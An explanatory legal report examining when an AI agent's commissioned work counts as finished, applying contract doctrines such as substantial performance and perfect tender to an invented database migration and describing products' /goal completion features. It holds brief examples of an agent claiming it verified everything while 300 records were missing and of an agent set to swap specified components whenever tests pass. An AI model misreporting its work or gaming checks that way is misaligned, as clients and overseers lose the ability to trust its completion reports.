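# What counts as finishing a job when the worker is an AI agent

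## The parties, the deliverable and the basic legal terms

An AI agent is a software system that takes a goal from a person, breaks it into steps and carries them out using tools such as a web browser or a database, with little human involvement. Businesses now give agents whole jobs, such as changing code, producing a market study or transferring a customer database. When the agent stops, somebody has to decide whether the job is finished. This can be hard because the work may be nearly right, and because the agent that did the work is usually also the one that reports it complete.

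Courts have been deciding when a job is finished for centuries, in disputes between builders and owners or sellers and buyers. The resulting rules of contract law settle when a customer must pay, when the customer may refuse the work and when the supplier gets a second try. These rules assume that each party is a person or a company, so their use for agent work depends on who the parties are and what one delivers to the other.

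### From the brief to the hand-over

The law professor Noam Kolt (2025), in a draft of *Governing AI Agents*, describes an agent as a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, surrounded by what developers call scaffolding, which lets it do more than produce text. The agent can split a large task into smaller ones and store information outside the model to fetch when needed. It can also call other software to query a search engine, read a company's private data or make a payment with the user's credentials. Kolt's example is an overseas holiday, for which the agent would have to compare destinations against the traveller's tastes and budget, plan an itinerary, book flights and rooms, and arrange the visa.

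A commissioned job starts with a brief, which gives the goal and whatever requirements the person thought to write down. If the brief states what must be true for the job to count as done, that statement is the completion condition. The agent then plans, acts, reads the results of its actions and adjusts. At the end it hands over the deliverable, usually with a completion report, which is its closing statement of what it did and whether the work is complete. The deliverable and the report are easy to confuse. In the holiday example, the deliverable is a set of bookings in the computers of airlines and hotels. A traveller without a booking cannot board the flight, even if the agent has reported that it is booked.

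Briefs also leave things out. Kolt borrows an example from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The sum is clear, but the brief leaves open whether any platform will do, whether the agent may pass work to other agents, and how often it should ask for consent. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, observe that computer scientists and lawyers both know this problem, which they call under-specification.

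### An invented commission

This report uses an invented commission as its running example. A firm, the client, wants to move 10,000 customer records to a new database. It orders the job for $2,000 from a provider, a company that sells work done by its AI agent. The deliverable consists of the import script (the program that loads the records into the new database), the cleaned data, and a report on the migration. The order contains 20 written requirements.

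The work meets 18 of them and fails two. The order names a software library (a package of ready-made code), but the script uses an equivalent one. The new database is also missing 300 records. In its completion report, which is separate from the report the client ordered, the agent says that it verified everything.

The job is 90 percent right by number of requirements and 97 percent right by number of records, but the client can't tell from either figure whether it owes $2,000. The 300 missing records could belong to dormant accounts or to the firm's best customers, and the substitute library could be irrelevant or one that nobody at the firm knows how to maintain.

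### Three settings

The same 300 records could go missing in three quite different relationships.

Suppose first that an employee of the firm runs the agent directly, on a subscription. The employee writes the instructions, looks at the result and decides whether to send the agent back to work. The firm's contract with the vendor is mostly about access. The law firm Faegre Drinker, in *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026), reports that vendors still sell most agents on standard "software as a service" terms. These typically commit the vendor to keeping the system available but give the customer little protection if it performs badly. Under these terms, the vendor may not have broken any promise when the records go missing.

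In the second setting, an evaluator sets the migration as a test, and no one has bought a database or owes payment for one. A grader, which may be a person, a test suite or another model, compares the deliverable with the completion condition, often using a rubric (a written list of criteria). The score may be used in a public ranking, in deciding whether to release the model, or in training its successor.

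The third setting is the invented commission, in which a client buys agent-made work from a provider who answers for it. Faegre Drinker recommend a similar arrangement, in which the vendor runs and maintains the agent, sells the resulting service, and remains responsible for its quality, much as an outsourcing company answers for its staff. The two sides would agree on measures such as timeliness and quality, and on remedies for failing to meet them.

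The agent and its mistakes may be identical in the first and third settings, but someone has made a court-enforceable promise about the deliverable only in the third. In that sense, contract law binds only there. For the user and the evaluator, it is a source of tested rules that they can adopt or ignore.

### Why the agent is not a party

The commission has two parties, the client and the provider. A party to a contract must be able to hold rights and owe duties, and the law gives that capacity to human beings and to bodies such as companies. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) treats software differently, defining an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to one without a person reviewing it. The Act's official comments describe the electronic agent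 as a tool and make whoever employs it responsible for the results. *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, by the law firm Proskauer, reports that every US state except New York has adopted the Act.

The drafters wrote that artificial intelligence might one day let programs act autonomously as well as automatically, and that courts could then read the definition to cover such programs. The Model Law on Automated Contracting reaches much the same result without relying on courts to interpret a definition. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted it in July 2024 (UN Information Service, 2024). Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome is not by itself a reason to deny the attribution. An optional article limits this rule where the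 user could not reasonably have expected the action and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The Model Law has no force until a country enacts it, but it shows that a provider would gain little by telling the client that the agent, and not the company, chose the wrong library.

The word "agent" suggests another route, since lawyers have long used it for a person who represents someone else, the principal. In her 2026 article *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency*, Deborah DeMott rejects the idea that software can fill this role. She was the sole Reporter, or drafter, of the 2006 *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's summary of US agency law. According to Mik's *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026), DeMott classes such a system as an "instrumentality" that one party builds and another uses, and as the common-law agent of neither.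 Agency requires two persons who consent to it. The representative owes the principal loyalty, submits to the principal's control and can be liable for losses, which presupposes assets to pay with. A program, however capable it is, has no legal capacity to do any of this.

DeMott does see some use for parts of agency law, such as apparent authority, which protects outsiders who reasonably believe, from a principal's conduct, that a representative may act for it. Mik is doubtful, because if the software is a tool, its user is liable anyway, and a customer talking to a shop's bot may not see the bot and the shop as separate. Mik's objection looks right for commissioned work, because the client already has a contract with the provider and can sue under it. Agency law also normally treats a principal as knowing material facts that its representative knows, and this rule would matter more. The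 provider in the commission could be treated as knowing that 300 records were missing if the agent's logs showed the gap, even though no employee had looked. DeMott thinks such a rule might simplify litigation. Mik urges caution, because information inside a neural network is hard to extract and is not obviously "knowledge".

Kolt (2026) also accepts the apparent consensus that AI agents are not agents at common law. He quotes the Restatement's comment that "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them", but points out that the comment begins with "at present". He still uses agency law as an "analytic lens", together with principal-agent theory, the branch of economics that studies what goes wrong when one party delegates work to another. Two of the problems he identifies arise in the commission. The agent has information about the failed records that the client lacks,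 and it used discretion over the library that the order may not have given it. The other two problems are loyalty and the delegation of work to further agents.

He is less hopeful about the traditional solutions. Rewards may not change how a software system pursues a goal, human monitors may not keep up with it, and it is unclear how anyone would impose a financial penalty on it. This gives a client a practical reason to care who the provider is, because a price reduction does influence a company that wants to be paid.

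DeMott warns that borrowing selectively from agency law can separate legal terms from the doctrines that give them meaning. Kolt's use seems modest enough to avoid this, since he takes only a list of problems from agency law and does not tell a court how to rule. But DeMott's warning applies equally to anyone who borrows from contract law. For example, an evaluator who passes a deliverable for "substantial performance", but forgets that the legal rule comes with a deduction from the price, is applying only part of the rule.

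Unlike DeMott, *The Phantom Agent* treats AI systems as "non-personal agents". It uses agency doctrines, among others, to attribute their conduct to human principals, so a human or a company is still responsible. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has discussed giving some AI systems legal personality. The Commission says it is "not clear presently" that any are advanced enough, but it expects the option to attract more attention if the technology moves quickly (Legal Futures, *Law Commission raises "radical" option of granting AI legal personality*).

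### Promises, conditions and delivery

A promise is a commitment to do something or bring something about. The provider promises the migration, and the client promises to pay $2,000. A breach is a failure, without legal excuse, to do what one promised. It normally gives the other side a claim for compensation, but only a material breach, one serious enough to defeat much of the point of the deal, releases the other side from its own duty to perform. If the order required all 10,000 records, the missing 300 are a breach, though whether it is material is open to argument.

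A condition is an event that must occur before a duty arises. Suppose the order said "The client pays only if a count shows 10,000 records in the new database." The count would be an express condition, and at 9,700 records the client would have no duty to pay. This is much harsher than a claim for compensation. FindLaw's *Am Jur 2d*, an excerpt from a US legal encyclopaedia, explains that an express condition requires literal performance, while other contractual promises generally require only substantial performance. A completion condition in an agent's brief is a condition in this legal sense only if the contract makes payment, or some other duty, depend on it.

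Whether someone has fully performed a contract depends on what the parties agreed, read in light of the circumstances. FindLaw cites a 1998 federal case, *Graham v. James*, in which a developer had agreed to deliver a beta version, an early release for testing. The program had a bug, but the evidence still supported the conclusion that he had fully performed. In a 1965 Missouri case, the contract called for crushed rock that met road-building specifications, but both sides knew that the contractor's equipment could not produce it. They actually intended him to crush the rock as directed and the owner to process it further, so he too had performed. Both cases are reasons not to decide whether the commission is complete simply by counting to 18.

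Tender is the act of offering the work as finished and ready for inspection. The provider tenders when it sends the script, the data and the report as the completed job. If its system automatically forwards the agent's completion report to the client, that message may be the tender. Acceptance is the client's taking the work as performance of the contract. (Lawyers also use the word for agreeing to an offer, which forms a contract.) A client can accept in words, by conduct, or by staying silent after a fair chance to inspect. Running the business on the new database for three months might well count as acceptance by conduct, but opening the files to look at them ordinarily would not.

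### Goods, services and digital content

In American law, Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that the states enact in their own versions, governs sales of goods, while judge-made common law generally governs services. The distinction matters because Article 2 applies perfect tender by default, which lets a buyer reject a delivery for any defect, while the common law applies substantial performance by default.

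The commission does not fit either label well. The script is software, the cleaned data is the client's own information in a new form, the report is a document, and moving the records is work. Even software alone is hard to classify. Gottlieb (2015), discussing aircraft accidents involving autopilot software, found it unclear whether a court would treat such software as a good under Article 2 or as a service under common law. In the well-known case *Advent Systems Ltd. v. Unisys Corp.* (1991), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, concluded that computer software is a good within the Code, but state courts remain free to read their own statutes differently.

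Some states now have a more detailed rule for deals that mix goods with other things. The Oklahoma Bar Journal describes a "hybrid transaction" under the amended Code as a sale of goods combined with services, a lease of other goods, or a sale, lease or licence of other property. In Illinois the new text took effect on January 1, 2025. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *810 ILCS 5/2-102*, if the goods side predominates, Article 2 applies to the transaction, though other law may still govern the parts that are not goods. If it does not predominate, only the Article 2 provisions that relate primarily to the goods apply. The client in the commission is paying mainly to have its records moved, so the service side probably predominates. Common law would then govern the commission as a whole, but Article 2 could still govern the quality of the script if a court regards the script as a good.

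The United Kingdom's *Consumer Rights Act 2015* treats digital content as a third category, alongside goods and services. The Act defines it as data produced and supplied in digital form, and the official explanatory notes extend this to bespoke content that results from a service such as website design. A script that a provider's agent wrote for a private customer would seem to qualify. The content must be of satisfactory quality by the standard of a reasonable person, who, the notes suggest, might expect a simple music file to play to the end but might not expect a complex program to be free of minor bugs on release. If it falls short, the customer can ask for repair or replacement, and later for a price reduction. The government created the category after commissioned research found it unclear whether digital content was goods, services or something else. This uncertainty remains for the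 client in the commission, because the Act's digital-content rules cover only contracts between a trader and a consumer. As a firm, the client would have to rely on its contract and on the general law of sales and services.

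## Choosing between strict conformity and substantial performance

The client in the commission received 18 of the 20 things it ordered. Under the perfect tender rule, it could refuse the work and keep its $2,000 because of either defect alone. Substantial performance would require it to pay, minus an allowance for the defects, unless the breach is material.

English courts began with the strict rule that under an "entire" contract, one side must finish the whole job before the other owes anything. They have usually read a promise to pay a lump sum as creating such a contract. The Law Reform Committee of South Australia's *Entire Contracts and the Rule in Cutter v Powell* (1986) describes a seaman who signed on to sail from Altona to London and back, with no wages due until the end of the voyage. In London the defendant stopped feeding the crew and told them to go ashore, saying he could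 find plenty of men who would make the return trip for their food alone. The seaman left, refused a later order to come back, and recovered nothing. The Committee calls this decision "quite unreasonable", but reports that courts apply the rule whether or not the result is fair. They generally disregard how much the other side gained from the unfinished work and whether the shortfall did any harm.

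The migration has a lump-sum price, so under this rule the provider would earn nothing for moving 9,700 records. Courts have softened the rule mainly through the doctrine of substantial performance, and the best-known American example is a case about plumbing.

### The wrong pipe in the walls

Jacob & Youngs built a country house for George Kent, a lawyer, for about $77,000. The specifications called for wrought-iron pipe "of Reading manufacture". Work ended in June 1914 and Kent moved in. The following March he learned that some of the pipe came from other factories. By then most of the plumbing was inside the walls, and replacing it would have meant demolishing substantial parts of the house. Kent's architect told the firm to replace the pipe anyway. The firm refused and sued for the unpaid $3,483.46 of the price.

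In *Jacob & Youngs, Inc. v Kent*, Cardozo (1921) ruled for the builder, writing for four of the seven judges on New York's highest court. The builder had offered to prove that the other brands matched Reading pipe in quality, appearance, market value and cost. The only difference was the maker's name, stamped on the pipe every six or seven feet. A subcontractor had used the wrong pipe through inattention, and nobody had meant to cheat Kent.

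Cardozo held that using the wrong pipe was a breach and that the builder owed compensation for it. But he refused to treat the Reading specification as a condition, which would have made one wrong length of pipe cost the builder the whole balance. Where the contract does not settle the point, a court has to decide whether to imply such a condition, and Cardozo told courts to weigh the purpose of the term, the desire it was meant to satisfy, the builder's excuse for departing from it, and the cruelty of insisting on it. On the facts the builder offered, all four weigh against implying one. Any of the pipe would have carried the water, Kent had given no reason for caring about the brand, the mistake was innocent, and correcting it meant tearing down walls. The court deducted nothing for the pipe, because the substitution had not lowered the value of the house.

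Cardozo limited the ruling. He wrote that a builder has no general licence to install whatever it considers "just as good", and that no court will tolerate a change that frustrates the contract's purpose. The parties could also have made payment conditional on perfect performance of every term by saying so clearly enough.

Judge McLaughlin, dissenting with two colleagues, would have let Kent keep the money. The house contained between 2,000 and 2,500 feet of pipe, and as far as the evidence showed, only about two-fifths came from Reading. After the first delivery, the builder's superintendent pointed out the specification to the plumbing foreman, and they checked the pipe and found it was Reading. From then on the plumbers ordered more pipe without naming a maker, and no one examined what arrived. McLaughlin thought this was either intentional or so negligent that it amounted to the same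 thing. He also thought Kent's reason for wanting Reading pipe was irrelevant. It "may have been a mere whim on his part," but he had contracted for it. McLaughlin quoted an 1858 decision, *Smith v. Brady*, in which the court said that a builder who has agreed to supply a plain Doric column may not put up a more elegant Corinthian column instead.

Goldberg (2015), in *Rethinking Jacob and Youngs v. Kent*, found in the trial record a simpler way to reach Cardozo's result. Clause 22 of the specifications provided that any named brand was "to be considered as a standard". A contractor who wanted to use another make had to apply to the architect in writing, state the difference in cost and get written approval. If the substituted pipe met the standard, the architect would have had no basis for refusing it. The builder's only failure was then not asking for approval, and Kent would have lost almost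 nothing as a result.

Goldberg's research also weakens the dissent's account of the facts, which McLaughlin called uncontradicted. The builder's lawyer had tried about twenty times to get witnesses to describe the pipe, and each time the trial judge sustained an objection. At an earlier trial, the jury heard this evidence and found for the builder, but the judge set the verdict aside. Kent had at first counterclaimed for $10,000, then dropped the claim. Goldberg believes Cardozo saw the whole complaint as strategic and doubted that Kent could have explained why the brand mattered. Cardozo doesn't say this in his opinion, but it would help explain his worry about punishing small faults heavily.

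### Deliberate departures

Cardozo was lenient only towards builders whose mistakes were unintentional and trivial. A "willful transgressor" had to accept the penalty. Goldberg shows that this restriction was about half a century old by 1921. He quotes a 1920 legal annotation stating the majority American rule that a builder who departs from the contract wilfully, meaning in bad faith, recovers nothing. But the contracts scholar Arthur Corbin had called this "altogether too strong a statement" a year earlier. Corbin thought that courts announcing the rule actually weighed both how badly the builder had behaved and how much it had left undone. He distinguished between builders who treat the contract as a scrap of paper, those who break it on purpose because of some hardship, and those who do not realise they are in breach.

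American law still contains both versions. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 312. Substantial Performance* (2025), a standard jury instruction, requires the party claiming payment to prove that it made a good-faith effort to comply and that any failures were so trivial that they "could have been easily fixed or paid for". The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, the American Law Institute's summary of US contract law, is closer to Corbin's view. Open Casebook's *Breach* reproduces the relevant sections, including an example in which a builder completes a $250,000 supermarket but, angry about an unrelated deal, refuses to install a compressor cover that another builder would install for $300. Although the omission is deliberate, the builder can still recover the unpaid $40,000, subject to the owner's claim for the cover. Goldberg compares wilfulness in the modern standard building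 contract to a dimmer, whereas Cardozo's words suggest an on/off switch.

Agent work makes wilfulness harder to judge. Suppose the migration log shows that the library specified in the order failed to install and that the agent then used another one in the script. The log records both the requirement and the departure from it, so this was not an oversight like the plumbers'. But good faith is a standard for people and companies, so a court would have to look at what the provider did. If its staff knew about the substitution and kept quiet, the departure looks wilful. If nobody at the company read the log, the situation is closer to that of the uninspected pipe, on which the New York judges split four to three.

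A provider that configures its agent to swap in cheaper components whenever the tests still pass would be in a worse position, because someone at the company decided in advance to ignore specifications. At the other extreme, a court might treat the provider as knowing everything in the agent's logs, the rule that DeMott thinks could simplify litigation. If the court also treated that knowledge as intention, every logged workaround would become a wilful breach, which seems too harsh when a substitution harms no one.

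### When a breach is material

Section 241 of the Restatement lists five circumstances that bear on whether a failure is material:

- how much of the benefit it reasonably expected the injured party will lose
- how adequately compensation can make up for that loss
- how much the party that failed to perform will forfeit
- how likely that party is to cure the failure, taking account of any reasonable assurances
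- how far its behaviour meets standards of good faith and fair dealing

The official comments describe these as circumstances to consider, not rules, and they reject any simple test based on the ratio of loss to price. In construction, for example, a defect that affects structural soundness ordinarily counts for more than others. The Restatement applies the list to a house with the wrong pipe, closely modelled on Kent's, and concludes that the breach is not material. New Jersey Courts' model jury charge *Claims of Breach* (1998) reprints the five factors in a footnote but gives jurors a shorter test, under which a breach is material if it seriously undermines what the contract was for, and a party has substantially performed if its good-faith effort achieved the essential purpose.

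In *Hoenig v Isaacs* (1952), the Court of Appeal held that a decorator had substantially performed a £750 contract to decorate and furnish a flat, even though a bookcase and a wardrobe were defective. The owner had refused to pay the outstanding £350, but the court required him to pay it, less the cost of correcting the furniture, which was about £55. Lord Justice Somervell thought the case was near the borderline.

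In *Bolton v Mahadeva* (1972), a contractor installed central heating for £560, but the house stayed too cold, the system gave off fumes, and he refused to fix it. isurv's *Bolton v Mahadeva* reports that the trial judge awarded him the price less £174, the cost of repairing the system. The Court of Appeal awarded him nothing because he had not substantially performed the contract.

The repairs came to about 7 percent of the price in the first case and 31 percent in the second, but Lord Justice Sachs explained *Bolton* mainly by the system's "general ineffectiveness" for its primary purpose, rather than by a percentage cut-off. The flat in the first case was still furnished despite a bad wardrobe, whereas the heating in *Bolton* left the house cold and full of fumes. A defect that cost far less than £174 to repair might have had the same effect on the household, though a court would then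 be more likely to expect a quick repair.

The result in *Bolton* has critics. In 1983 the Law Commission proposed that a customer should pay for the value of an incomplete job, up to a proportionate share of the price, unless the contract provided otherwise. One commissioner dissented, and Parliament has not enacted the proposal. English lawyers also disagree about how substantial performance fits with entire contracts. Judge Newey, in a summary in isurv's *Holland Hannen & Cubitts v WHTSO*, said that "complete performance" of an entire contract means substantial performance. But the textbook writer Treitel, quoted by the Law Reform Committee of South Australia, saw no room for the doctrine where an obligation is truly entire. A provider that has agreed to a lump sum "on completion" therefore cannot be certain that completing 97 percent of the records is enough, and the answer may also depend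 on which records are missing.

### Perfect tender and its limits

A buyer of goods in the United States has a much stronger position. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2-601*, that state's enactment of the Uniform Commercial Code rule, applies whenever the goods or their delivery "fail in any respect to conform to the contract". The buyer may then reject everything, accept everything, or accept some commercial units and reject the rest. A commercial unit is whatever the trade treats as a single whole, such as one machine or a suite of furniture. The defect does not have to matter to anyone. Under this wording, Kent could have rejected a truckload of Cohoes pipe on delivery.

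Several other rules reduce the effect of this one. The parties can agree to limit the buyer's remedies, and the seller often has a right to cure a defective delivery. A buyer who has already accepted the goods can undo the acceptance only if the defect substantially impairs their value to it. The biggest exception, in section 2-612, is for instalment contracts, in which the seller delivers in separate lots for separate acceptance. The buyer can reject a lot only if the defect substantially impairs the value of that lot and the seller can't cure it. The buyer can treat the whole contract as broken only if the defects substantially impair the value of the whole. If a provider sold cleaned customer lists in ten monthly batches, and a court regarded them as goods, the client couldn't cancel all ten just because the third was 30 names short.

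The United Kingdom limits rejection more directly. Under section 15A of the Sale of Goods Act 1979, a business buyer cannot reject goods for breach of the Act's implied terms about description, quality or correspondence with a sample if the breach is so slight that rejection would be unreasonable. The buyer must keep the goods but can claim compensation. The parties can contract out of this rule. It brings English commercial sales law closer to Cardozo's approach than American sales law is, although the seller has to prove that the breach is slight enough to make rejection unreasonable.

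### Whether the reasons fit agent work

The law treats a house and a crate of onions differently for reasons that have little to do with the labels "goods" and "services". We should be able to ask whether each reason applies to an agent's work.

The most important factor is whether the worker can take the work back. Cardozo thought it harsh to imply a strict condition when the work has become part of the owner's land, and reasonable to imply one when the owner can return it. The Restatement's comments give the same reason for the strictness of sales law. A seller can resell rejected goods, but a builder can salvage nothing from a house on another person's land. The comments add that a seller is worse off if it made the goods specially for the buyer.

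A digital file differs from both a building and ordinary goods. After a rejection, the provider still has its own copy, which it can correct and send again without demolishing anything. Rerunning the import may take minutes. This favours strictness, because the provider can often meet the strict standard for much less than the price it stands to lose. On the other hand, the provider can't resell a rejected file, because nobody else wants to buy this client's customer records.

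Also, a client that rejects the migration may still have a working script and 9,700 records in its database, whereas a buyer who refuses onions does not keep them. If one small defect let the client withhold payment, it could get almost the whole job for free. This seems a stronger argument for leniency than any that Jacob & Youngs had, since Kent could not copy his house. Contract law partly solves this problem because a party that chooses to accept incomplete work normally has to pay a reasonable sum for it, as the Law Reform Committee explains. But the provider would have to find out that the client was still using the files, and a script running on a private server is harder to spot than a family living in a house.

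How much the worker would forfeit also matters, apart from whether it can recover the work. According to the Restatement's comments, a failure is less likely to be material if it comes late, after a great deal of preparation or performance. A builder who loses the contract price has already paid for months of labour and materials. If an agent's provider spent only $50 on computing and an hour of an employee's time, it would lose mostly profit, which is a weaker reason to excuse its mistakes. Some providers would lose more, because they spend weeks preparing an agent for a client's systems or have engineers review everything it produces.

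An evaluator who fails a benchmark migration because of one missing record usually deprives no one of payment, so the main argument for leniency in the building cases does not apply. Any argument for partial credit must rest on what the score is for.

Complexity is another of Cardozo's reasons. He expected a wider margin of error in a mansion or a skyscraper than in a sale of ordinary goods, since an owner who orders thousands of parts can reasonably expect a few to be wrong. For an agent, converting the dates in a spreadsheet resembles a sale of ordinary goods, while building a full accounting system is more like building a mansion.

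But the size of the job is a poor excuse for a defect that a machine can find immediately. A single database query, which is no harder to write for 10 million records than for 10,000, would have shown that the migration was 300 records short. Complexity is a better excuse for faults that no reasonable test would have found, such as an unusual name that the script garbles only when it appears with a rare address format.

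Equivalence is the hardest reason to apply to an AI agent's work. Cardozo noted that a substitution may mean one thing in art and another in "mere utility". A software library seems to fall under utility, but unlike pipe, it may be changed or abandoned by its maintainers after it is installed, or they may discover a security hole in it. Two libraries can also produce identical output on the day of delivery but differ in their licences, or in whether anyone at the client's firm knows how to use them. A provider that wants to rely on equivalence should therefore have to show more than a passing test. Clause 22 offers a sensible compromise, because it accepts that a brand name may stand for a level of quality but has someone on the owner's side approve the substitute before the plumber installs it.

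### Enforcing the terms as written

Some scholars think courts should do much less of this weighing. Robert Scott, to whom Goldberg responds, thinks *Jacob & Youngs* is wrong. Scott and Jody Kraus argue that there is a strong presumption that commercially sophisticated parties understand the words they sign, so if the contract makes payment conditional, a court should not assume that they meant a less strict term.

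Schwartz and Scott argue that a builder who has already received most of the price, and who owes only the drop in the building's market value if it errs, has little reason to spend money on avoiding errors. Reading the stamp on each delivery of pipe would have cost Jacob & Youngs almost nothing. They also object that courts applying words like "willful" and "good faith" give builders little idea of what they must do. Schwartz and Scott would normally make the builder pay the full cost of correcting the work, even where that greatly exceeds the gain in value, and they cite the standard form of the American Institute of Architects as evidence that parties want this.

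Goldberg replies that parties who understand their contract should also understand the law that applies to it. Kent used a form printed for the whole country, and New York courts already applied substantial performance to such forms, even where the final payment depended on an architect's certificate, as it did in Kent's contract. Goldberg concedes that the contract contained strict language of the kind Cardozo said was missing. That makes this the weakest part of his defence, because parties can know that courts will soften a strict clause without agreeing that they should.

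He is more convincing about incentives. Reading the stamps would have taken little effort, but an owner looking for an excuse could have picked on some other detail. Builders would therefore take excessive precautions against every possible complaint and pass the cost on to their customers. The architects' form requires the contractor to correct defective work at its own expense, but Goldberg points out that if the owner keeps the work uncorrected, the form reduces the price by an "appropriate and equitable" amount. The parties had deliberately chosen a standard as vague as the one that Schwartz and Scott criticise.

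Whether strict conformity or substantial performance suits agent work better probably depends on the requirement. A provider can check a record count, a file format or the name of a library automatically on every job, so strictly enforcing those terms would cause little of the waste that Goldberg fears. His argument is stronger for terms such as "clear documentation" or "clean code", where a determined client can always find something to criticise. Agents may make this problem worse. A client that regrets its purchase could have another agent check the deliverable line by line overnight and list many trivial defects, whereas Kent needed people to open up his plumbing.

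Even courts that accept substantial performance differ on how far the parties can exclude it. The New Jersey Courts' charge cites *Dunkin' Donuts v. Middletown Donut Corp.* (1985), in which a franchisee had under-reported his sales, a ground for termination under the contract. The trial court upheld the termination but ordered the company to pay him for the value of the business. The state's supreme court reversed that order, holding that it could not rewrite clear terms to soften a forfeiture. The notes to the California instruction cite *Magic Carpet Ride v. Rugger Investment Group* (2019), where the contract made time "of the essence". The court held that this clause did not automatically make late performance a breach, because enforcing it might cause a forfeiture for one side and a windfall for the other. A client that writes "every requirement is a condition of payment" will therefore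 probably, but not certainly, be able to enforce it.

### The library and the missing records

The order in the commission includes no term for what happens if the work falls short, so a common-law court would apply the general test of materiality. The missing records are the better reason for refusing to pay, although they make up only 3 percent of the total.

Suppose the 300 customers have open orders, and the client has already deleted its old database. The client can't ship those orders and would struggle to prove how much business it lost, so compensation may be inadequate. The provider would lose only the fairly small amount it spent on the job. The agent's statement that it verified everything also weighs against the provider, because a simple count would have disproved it. The breach therefore looks material. If the client still has the old database and the provider offers to import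 the missing records that afternoon, the case for material breach is weaker, because the likelihood of a cure is one of the five factors. If the 300 accounts closed ten years ago and the client keeps them only as an archive, omitting the same 3 percent is probably a minor breach.

Missing records may also matter because other records depend on them. The Restatement gives the example of a contractor who agrees to put up ten signs advertising a motel but puts up only eight. If each sign works by itself, he can recover the price of the eight. If they form a series that begins "10 more miles to B's place", the missing signs spoil the whole sequence, and he recovers nothing under the contract. A mailing list is like the independent signs, since it loses little beyond the missing names. In an accounting database, where thousands of invoices refer to customer records, 300 missing records could make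 every sales total wrong.

The library is closer to the Reading pipe. If it does the same job under an acceptable licence and the client's staff can maintain it, the client has lost very little, and a court would probably find the breach immaterial. Rewriting a script to use a different library is much easier than replacing pipes inside a wall, so the client's demand for the right one is less oppressive than Kent's. That is a reason to make the provider correct the script or pay for the correction, but not to let the client withhold the price of the whole migration.

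The library would be a material defect if, for example, its licence prohibited commercial use and the client could not legally run the script. If a court decided that the commission was mainly a sale of goods, the perfect tender rule would apply, and the client could reject the delivery because of the library alone, even if the defect was trivial and all 10,000 records had arrived.

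## Writing the completion condition into the agent's instructions

The client ordered all 10,000 records and named the library, but did not specify which requirements the provider had to meet before the client owed anything, how either side would check them, or what the agent should do if it could not meet one. Several products now let users settle some of this before work starts.

### How current products take a completion condition

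OpenAI added a /goal command to Codex, its coding agent, on 30 April 2026. *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (Willison, 2026) describes it as a loop in which Codex keeps working until it judges the goal complete or uses up its budget of tokens, the small units of text in which vendors measure model use. OpenAI moved the feature out of its experimental stage three weeks later (gihyo.jp, 2026).

The user types the command and then describes the goal. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, this description is both the agent's first instruction and its completion criteria. An agent normally works for one stretch, called a turn, and then waits for the user. If the goal is still open when a turn ends, the software automatically starts another.

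OpenAI's *Follow a goal* recommends one objective and one stopping condition, and offers sample goals to copy. One of the samples, for improving a set of prompts, contains six parts that a user could adapt to most jobs:

- the outcome (the prompts reach a target score)
- the way of checking it (a named evaluation command)
- a constraint (edits stay small)
- a boundary (only the prompts in a named file or directory)
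- an iteration policy (rerun the evaluation and inspect the failures after every change)
- a reason to stop early (further changes would need "product or policy guidance")

Codex decides when its own work is done. The blogger 60ke, in *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, quotes the prompt that Codex sends the model before each automatic turn. It tells the model to treat completion as unproven, derive concrete requirements from the goal, and check the current state of the work against them. It also forbids redefining success as whatever the model has already finished. An agent that followed this prompt would have counted the customer records before reporting that it had verified everything, though it would still have been checking its own work.

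In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a second model makes the decision. The user again types /goal and a condition. After each turn, this small, fast model reads the condition and the conversation so far, and returns a verdict of met, not yet met or impossible, with a short reason. If the verdict is "not yet met", Claude uses the reason to guide its next turn. The second model can't run commands or open files, so Anthropic advises users to choose a condition that Claude's own output can demonstrate. "All the records are in the new database" would be a poor condition for the migration, because the second model could only rely on Claude's claim. "Claude has counted the customers in both databases and the totals match" is better, because both totals will appear in the conversation.

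Anthropic's *Define outcomes* describes a third arrangement, used in Claude Managed Agents, a service for developers who build agents on Claude. The developer must supply a description of the deliverable and a rubric. A grader checks the deliverable against each criterion separately and sends its findings back to the agent, which revises the work. The grader has its own context window (the text a model can take into account at one time), to keep the main agent's reasons for its choices from influencing the grading. Anthropic recommends criteria such as "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values" over "The data looks good". A developer without a rubric can give Claude a good example of the deliverable and ask it to turn the example's strengths into criteria.

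Nous Research, another AI developer, modelled the /goal command in its Hermes agent on OpenAI's. Nous Research's *Persistent Goals (/goal)* describes an optional "completion contract" with fields for the outcome, its verification, constraints, boundaries and when to stop. The user can also add a "quality gate", a command that must run without an error before a judge model considers whether the goal is complete. A gate that compared the two databases would have kept the migration open while any customer was missing, however confidently the agent reported that it had finished.

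### When the budget runs out

An agent can run out of budget before it reaches its goal. The Codex software then marks the goal as limited by its budget, a status that the model can't set or remove. The model also receives a prompt, quoted by 60ke, to start no new substantive work, summarise its progress, identify what remains and leave the user a clear next step. In *Codex Source Dive (II)*, luna-shi gives an example in which a user wants a slow checkout page to respond in under 120 milliseconds. If Codex has cut the time from 180 to 130 milliseconds when its budget runs out, it has made progress but has not met the goal.

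Claude Code users can write their own limit into the condition, and Anthropic suggests the words "or stop after 20 turns". Read literally, "all records match, or stop after 20 turns" gives the agent two ways to satisfy the condition, so the log might show an achieved goal after 20 unsuccessful turns. It would be safer to also require Claude to state, when it stops, whether the records match. If the user's credit runs out, Claude Code clears the goal and prints a warning, but reaching a usage limit only pauses the goal.

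Managed Agents allows three iterations by default and 20 at most. After the last one, the result is "max_iterations_reached", and the agent gets one final, ungraded turn. Hermes pauses after 20 turns, though the user can resume the goal and reset the count.

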